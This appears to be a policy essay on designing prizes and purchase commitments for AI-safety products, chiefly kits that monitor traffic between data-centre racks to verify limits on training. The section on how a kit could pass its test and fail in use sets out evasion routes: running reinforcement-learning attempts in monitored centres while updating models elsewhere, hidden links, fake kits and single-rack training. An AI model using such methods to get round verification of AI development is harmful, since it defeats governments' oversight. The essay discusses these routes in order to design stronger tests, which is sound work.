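Some owners might install a kit anyway. A developer that had publicly promised to slow down could use one to prove that it was keeping that promise. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that companies could adopt traffic limits voluntarily before any law required them. Governments could install kits in their own data centres, and an owner worried about theft might value the limit on traffic.

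However, the keenest buyers would be owners who never intended to train models, because a company that uses its racks only to answer customers' requests gives up very little by installing the kit. The funder could spend the whole $200 million on such companies without preventing any training runs, though it would still get working factories and experience of using the kits. To get more than that, it could restrict the top-up to racks with the fast connections that training needs, but the owners of those racks have the most to lose and would be the hardest to persuade.

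The market test is also weaker here because a data-centre owner who pays for a monitoring kit may prefer that it doesn't work, whereas a poor country that pays for a vaccine wants it to work. Strong sales of the kit are therefore not a reliable sign of quality.

### How a kit could pass the test and fail in use

Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious loophole. A model makes many attempts at a task, and developers then adjust it to favour the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. A developer could therefore run the attempts in a monitored data centre, where they would look innocent, and adjust the model on a much smaller set of chips elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that developers could probably work around existing prototypes in this way, although stricter measures might still gain a year or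 more if governments introduced them early enough.

The term sheet's phrase "by any method" doesn't cover this, because some of the cheating would happen on chips without a kit. So the attackers should also get a small unmonitored cluster to use alongside the 16 racks. That would make the test much harder to pass, and perhaps no traffic limit could pass it without other checks.

A kit might also miss a hidden connection between racks, or an owner might swap it for a convincing fake after the judges leave. And if engineers find a way to train large models within a single rack, limits on traffic between racks won't prevent that training. The judges can add new attacks to the test, but kits already in use would not change unless the contract required suppliers to update them.

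Governments could also choose a rule that allows some training below a set limit. Compliance would arguably be harder to check, and a kit that blocks all large training would be the wrong product. Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification (*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*).

### Would it need a law?

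The funder's top-up would be unnecessary if a law or treaty required owners to switch off chips that inspectors couldn't monitor. An owner who had to choose between a $30,000 kit and an idle $5 million rack would buy the kit at full price. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to switch off AI chips whenever inspectors can't be sure that nobody is using them for banned training. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats switching off the chips as a last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring, and notes that it would eliminate all income from inference.

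Without a law, the top-up is probably too small to matter. Suppose a supplier would have to spend $60 million on research. It earns $22,000 on each subsidised kit and expects to sell 1,000 kits if there is no law and 10,000 if there is. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5% to 20%. If the chance of a law is 10%, the supplier can expect about $42 million from subsidised sales, which is less than the research would cost, so it stays out. Its return would depend on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which it can't influence through better engineering.

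The funder could take over that risk by guaranteeing to buy any unsold kits up to a total of 3,000. The supplier would then earn at least $66 million. If no law passed and owners bought only 1,000 kits, the funder would spend $80 million and own 2,000 kits that nobody wanted yet. It could lend them to public data centres or keep them ready for a future agreement, though they would fit fewer new racks the longer they were stored.

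Waiting for a law is risky too, because governments may be reluctant to require a device that doesn't exist. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if the tools were closer to ready. But to get them closer to ready, a funder needs a design that has survived serious attack and a manufacturer that can produce it quickly. It could get both without subsidising 10,000 sales. Since some of the capable teams are already known, the funder could pay two or three of them to build rival prototypes, offer a prize to anyone else who beats them, and sign a contract for factory capacity once a law looked likely.

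## How large must the promise be, and who would believe it?

A company will work towards a reward only if the reward covers the cost of trying, after allowing for the chance of failure and the wait for the money. Suppose the company spends C on research at the start and has a chance p of collecting a reward X after t years. If its investors require a yearly return of r, the condition is

pX/(1 + r)^t ≥ C

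For example, research on a security device might cost $40 million. The company has a 25% chance of collecting the reward in three years' time, and its investors want 15% a year. The smallest reward that would persuade it to start is

$40 million × 1.15³ ÷ 0.25 = $243 million

The funder has to set aside six times the $40 million cost of the research, but on average it pays only $61 million, because there is a three-in-four chance that it pays nothing. If the company could spend the $40 million in three equal yearly instalments, the reward could fall to $213 million.

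The reward here is what the company keeps after production costs. A supplier earning $22,000 on each chip-monitoring kit, as in the sample term sheet, would need to sell about 11,000 kits to make $243 million.

| What changes | Smallest reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $243 million |
| The company waits five years instead of three | $322 million |
| It sees a one-in-five chance that the funder won't pay | $304 million |
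| Two rivals have the same chance of success, and those that succeed share the reward equally | $316 million |
| All three changes together | $522 million |

Attracting rival companies gives the funder a better chance of success. If three companies have independent chances, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, compared with 25% for a single company. But if companies doubt that the funder will pay, it must offer an extra $61 million even if it fully intends to pay, and it gets nothing in return for the increase.

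*Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) applied similar reasoning on a far larger scale. It assumed ten vaccine candidates, each with a 30% chance of success, and estimated their costs from an industry survey. In its simulations, each successful firm received $37.7 billion on average, so a 30% chance of success was worth $11.3 billion to a firm deciding whether to invest. The firm with the highest costs expected to spend $9 billion on average, and it took part in 78% of the simulations.

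Each firm would have made 750 million doses a year, so the award comes to about $50 a dose, compared with the $19.50 that the American government paid Pfizer. The proposal was expensive partly because it would have paid every successful firm the same amount, which had to be enough to attract firms with high costs. Even so, average spending of $110 billion would have produced a net benefit of $2.8 trillion.

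### Why offering too little can be the costlier mistake

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal pilot's long-term price of $3.50 a dose with a price of $2. The lower price would have saved $1.50 a dose for other health programmes but made a refusal more likely. It is better only if the risk of refusal is no higher than

1.50h/(0.063 − 3.55h)

Here h is the number of healthy years that a dollar buys in other programmes, and 0.063 is the number of healthy years that one dose of vaccine provides. At the lower price, donors pay $3.55 per dose, including the top-up and distribution, minus the copayment.

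| Cost of a healthy year in other programmes | Highest acceptable risk of refusal |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

At $1,638 per healthy year, the $1.50 saved would buy about 0.0009 of a healthy year elsewhere. A refusal would lose about 0.061 of a healthy year, more than 60 times as much.

In their main text, Kremer and colleagues say that $3.50 was a better price than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk of refusal. They say this result applies when the alternative use of the money just meets the World Health Organization's threshold for high cost-effectiveness, which is $1,638 per healthy year. But their appendix gives 1.5% for that threshold, and the 4% figure would fit an alternative costing about $650 per healthy year. With either figure, a small risk of refusal outweighs the saving unless donors have a much better use for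 the money.

The calculation treats a refusal as final. In practice, donors could return with a better offer, so a low first offer might delay the programme by a year rather than end it. But companies that expect a better offer have a reason to refuse the first one.

A copayment that is too high can do similar damage. Kremer and colleagues estimate that abolishing the pilot's 20-cent copayment would have been worthwhile if it had increased vaccine use by 5%, even with the $150 alternative. Full participation by India would have increased use by about 53%. Without the copayment, however, the donors would have lost the market test.

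ZEW also advises funders to set rewards for AI safety on the high side if in doubt. That is reasonable when the product's value is clear and the test is sound. But nobody has estimated the benefit of a chip-monitoring kit using a measure like healthy years gained per vaccine dose, and if the test is bad, a larger reward mostly attracts more people to exploit it.

### Asking companies what they need

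Companies have a reason to exaggerate when a funder asks how large a reward they need. ZEW proposes a survey that would penalize exaggeration, based on a technique called choice matching.

The European Union would first signal that it was ready to commit a lot of money. Developers would then register, and only registered developers could win the next milestone. The organisers would ask a random selection of them what minimum reward would make them compete and how much they would pay, at most, for an advanced AI chip. Ideally, each developer would then have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. ZEW assumes that developers with more expensive plans need more computing power and so value chips more highly.

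Suppose a developer needs $150 million and values a chip at $30,000. If it asks for $300 million, the organisers treat it like a developer that really needs that much and values a chip at $40,000, so the first developer loses $10,000 on every chip it buys. Once the organisers have all the answers, they choose a reward that would attract enough developers and fit the budget.

The penalty has to be large to deter exaggeration. If exaggerating raised the reward by $20 million and the developer had a 25% chance of winning, the lie would be worth $5 million on average. The developer would have to buy 500 overpriced chips to lose that much.

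The survey can also encourage developers to understate their needs, although ZEW expects it to discourage this too. A developer that understated its needs would get chips for less than they were worth to it. The main deterrent would be the risk that the reward ended up too small.

The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial of choice matching. Researchers asked people in Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels in the city, and the second question was about donations to reforestation. The method works only if people expect the two answers to rise together, but just 54% did, and 25% expected the opposite. Choice matching also left people less sure that they understood the survey.

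AI developers could break the assumption too. A company that already owns plenty of chips might need a large reward because it would have to take scarce researchers off other work. ZEW acknowledges that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude to push rewards up. Collusion would be easier among a handful of large companies than among the residents of Warsaw. Registration would also exclude a company founded after the list closed, at least until the next milestone.

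The review found better evidence for telling people that they will earn the most by being honest. But this works only if they believe it, and a company with $243 million at stake would check whether it was true.

An auction is probably more reliable when companies know their costs. In the COVID-19 proposal, the funder would publish the award each firm would get if it accepted one firm, two firms, and so on. Firms would report their costs, and the funder would accept as many as were willing to take part at the award listed for that number. A firm's report would affect whether it took part, but not how much it received. If it overstated its costs, it could lose a profitable place, and if it understated them, it might have to work at a loss. But a company that hasn't started its research can only guess at its costs, and an auction excludes companies that come along later.

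### What makes a promise enforceable

A government can bind its successors by making a promise that companies can enforce in court, as the vaccine blueprint intended. The Center for Global Development compares such a promise to a government bond, which obliges future administrations to repay the lender. American law waives the government's immunity from lawsuits over contracts of this kind, though an administration would need specific authority from Congress to sign one.

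A contract helps only if a court can tell whether the funder has broken it. A supplier can do very little to enforce a promise to reward "important progress on alignment", but much more to enforce a promise to pay $20,000 for each kit that passes a published test.

The supplier also has to trust the judges. Under the Center for Global Development's *Model term sheet for Framework Agreement* (2005), the funder covers the independent committee's members against legal claims over their work. Without that protection, a judge might approve a product to avoid a lawsuit from a company that would lose $243 million if the product were rejected.

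Judges make mistakes, so the contract should allow appeals. For example, a supplier could have 60 days to appeal a rejection to a second panel, which would check only whether the judges ran the promised test and followed the published rules. If the panel could also reconsider the product's merits, nearly every rejected supplier would appeal, and the funder would need twice as many experts.

Suppliers don't need protection from every risk. According to the Center for Global Development's *Structure and arrangements*, vaccine companies accepted that sponsors should be free to switch to a better product, because companies face the same risk in rich countries. Companies can reduce that risk by making a better vaccine, but they can't stop a funder from changing its mind.

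### The prize that disappeared with FTX

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of FTX's founders, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. For example, the fund estimated that if people developed advanced AI by 2070, there was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it. Anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000.

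The fund could change any rule in the first two weeks and clarify the rules later, and it would decide for itself whether an entry had changed its mind. Because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, the fund arranged for an independent panel of skilled forecasters to look for deserving entries it had missed.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that payment seemed very unlikely and encouraged entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest in 2023. That contest paid a total of less than a sixth of the largest single prize the Future Fund had advertised.

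The panel might have corrected a biased decision, but it had no money to pay the winners. Kremer's view that good rules matter more than a separate account is plausible for a government or the World Bank, but it is poor advice for a donor whose wealth depends on one volatile company. Delaney recommends that donors use a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy. The donor should also hand over the cash before anyone starts work. Even then the money may not be completely safe, because courts can sometimes recover gifts a donor made shortly before going bankrupt.

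### A permanent home for commitments

The World Bank held the money for the pneumococcal pilot, but many schemes either fall outside a development bank's mandate or are too small to justify their own trust fund. The Center for Global Development proposes an "AMC bank", a permanent institution for such schemes that would make their long-term promises more credible. The Center says the bank would take time to build and leaves open who would host it.

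*Financing vaccine equity*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, outlines a similar "Advance Commitment Facility" for pandemics, which would help poorer countries respond quickly by making financing available when they need it.

A bank could also back several promises with less money than separate funders would need. Suppose it made ten promises of $243 million, each with an independent 25% chance of falling due. Ten separate funds would have to hold $2.43 billion between them. A bank holding enough for six payouts, about $1.46 billion, would have a 0.4% chance of running short.

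Promises about AI safety would probably not come due independently, though. If better AI suddenly made research easier, seven or eight suppliers might succeed within a year, and the bank couldn't pay them all. It would have to hold more money or find a government to guarantee the rest.

### When the donor owns shares in an AI company

Many of the donors who could afford a large commitment hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so their interests may conflict with the fund's purpose. Suppose a donor with $10 billion of shares in an AI company promises $243 million for a device that verifies limits on training. If the device makes a strict law more likely and the shares fall by 3%, the donor loses $300 million, which is more than the reward. The donor may want the device and still be tempted to set a test that no supplier can pass. A donor could also choose a test that the company's models pass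 easily and its rivals' models fail.

Delaney recommends independent judges for such donors, but this is not enough if the donor writes the specification, because judges can only apply the test they are given. The donor should give up control of the specification, the choice of judges and any decision to cancel.

Neutral judges would still be hard to find. Many people who understand these products work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope for grants from the same donors. A standards body could require judges to disclose such interests and could exclude anyone with a direct stake in the result. Some conflicts would remain in such a small field, so the judges should publish their test data for outsiders to check.

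### If AI does the research first

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over much of AI research before a typical commitment would end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

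Their biggest reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts hadn't changed much. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The new forecast could also be wrong, and the models Epoch AI tested that month still fell short of its standard for staff. But a funder signing a five-year contract has to allow for the possibility that the forecast is right.

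Faster AI could make the research much cheaper. If, a year from now, the security device would cost $10 million to develop instead of $40 million and take one year instead of three, a company with the same 25% chance of success would need a reward of only $46 million. A promise of $243 million would then be more than five times as large as necessary.

Companies that expected this would also have a reason to wait. A company that started today would finish in three years, while a rival that started next year would finish a year before it and spend a quarter as much. The promise might produce no work for a year. The delay would do little harm if the better AI came, but if it didn't, the funder would have lost a year.

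AI progress could also make a product unnecessary. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. If countries had to make a copayment, they would decline to buy the vaccine and the donors would keep their money. But the company would bear the whole loss, so a company that anticipated this risk would demand a larger reward at the start.

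The most serious danger is that the product comes too late. A three-year project that begins now will finish at the end of 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that could be two years after governments most needed a way to check what data centres were doing.

Long commitments would be more useful if companies or governments slowed AI development, because researchers would have more time and governments would need equipment to verify the slowdown. A funder could reasonably make a long commitment for that possibility, as long as it didn't use money that urgent projects need now.

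### Does it pay to invest first?

Delaney suggests that investing now and paying later could more than double what a donor's money buys, if investment returns are very high. In the $40 million example, the average payout is $61 million after three years, and the amount the funder would have to invest today to cover it depends on how fast its investments grow:

| Yearly growth of the funder's investments | Amount needed today |
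|---|---|
| 5% | $53 million |
| 15% | $40 million |
| 30% | $28 million |

If the funder can earn 15% on its money, the same return that the company's investors require, waiting saves it nothing. If it can earn 30%, waiting saves it $12 million. A commenter on Delaney's essay pointed out that this saving would disappear if the investors could also earn 30% elsewhere, because they would then want a reward of $352 million.

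It is also difficult to keep money safe while growing it at 30% a year. Government bonds in an escrow account might earn 5%. If the funder keeps its AI shares instead, companies may think there is a one-in-five chance that it won't be able to pay, and ask for $304 million. The funder would then need about $35 million today, even if its shares grew by 30% a year. That is still less than $40 million, but most of the gain has gone. Delaney's argument therefore works best for a donor that companies trust to pay even after a crash in AI shares.

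### Shorter promises and earlier money

When the technology is changing quickly, a funder can make a series of short promises. It might offer a reward for a working prototype within 18 months, then decide whether to pay for production. A company would get its first payment sooner, and the funder could write the next specification after examining the prototype. But the first reward would have to cover the whole cost of the prototype, because the company couldn't count on a second.

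A longer contract could include fixed dates on which an independent panel decides whether the target still makes sense. This protects the funder from paying for something useless, but companies would risk having the target canceled. If a company expects a one-in-five chance of cancellation, the $243 million reward has to rise to $304 million. The funder could avoid this increase by promising to refund the company's research costs, with 15% interest, if the panel cancels the target. The contract would need a cap on the refund and an auditor to stop companies from inflating their costs.

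The contract should also list the events that justify cancellation. The Center for Global Development describes a standard clause, called force majeure, that voids a contract if unforeseeable events fundamentally change the situation. AI progresses so quickly that a funder that regretted its promise could invoke such a clause in almost any year.

Grants can reduce the size of the promise and the wait for money. If the funder pays half of the $40 million at the start, the smallest reward falls from $243 million to $122 million. The company then needs to raise only $20 million, and would lose less if the funder collapsed. The funder takes on more of the risk, but that is probably better than waiting for companies to find investors when governments may need the device in 2027.
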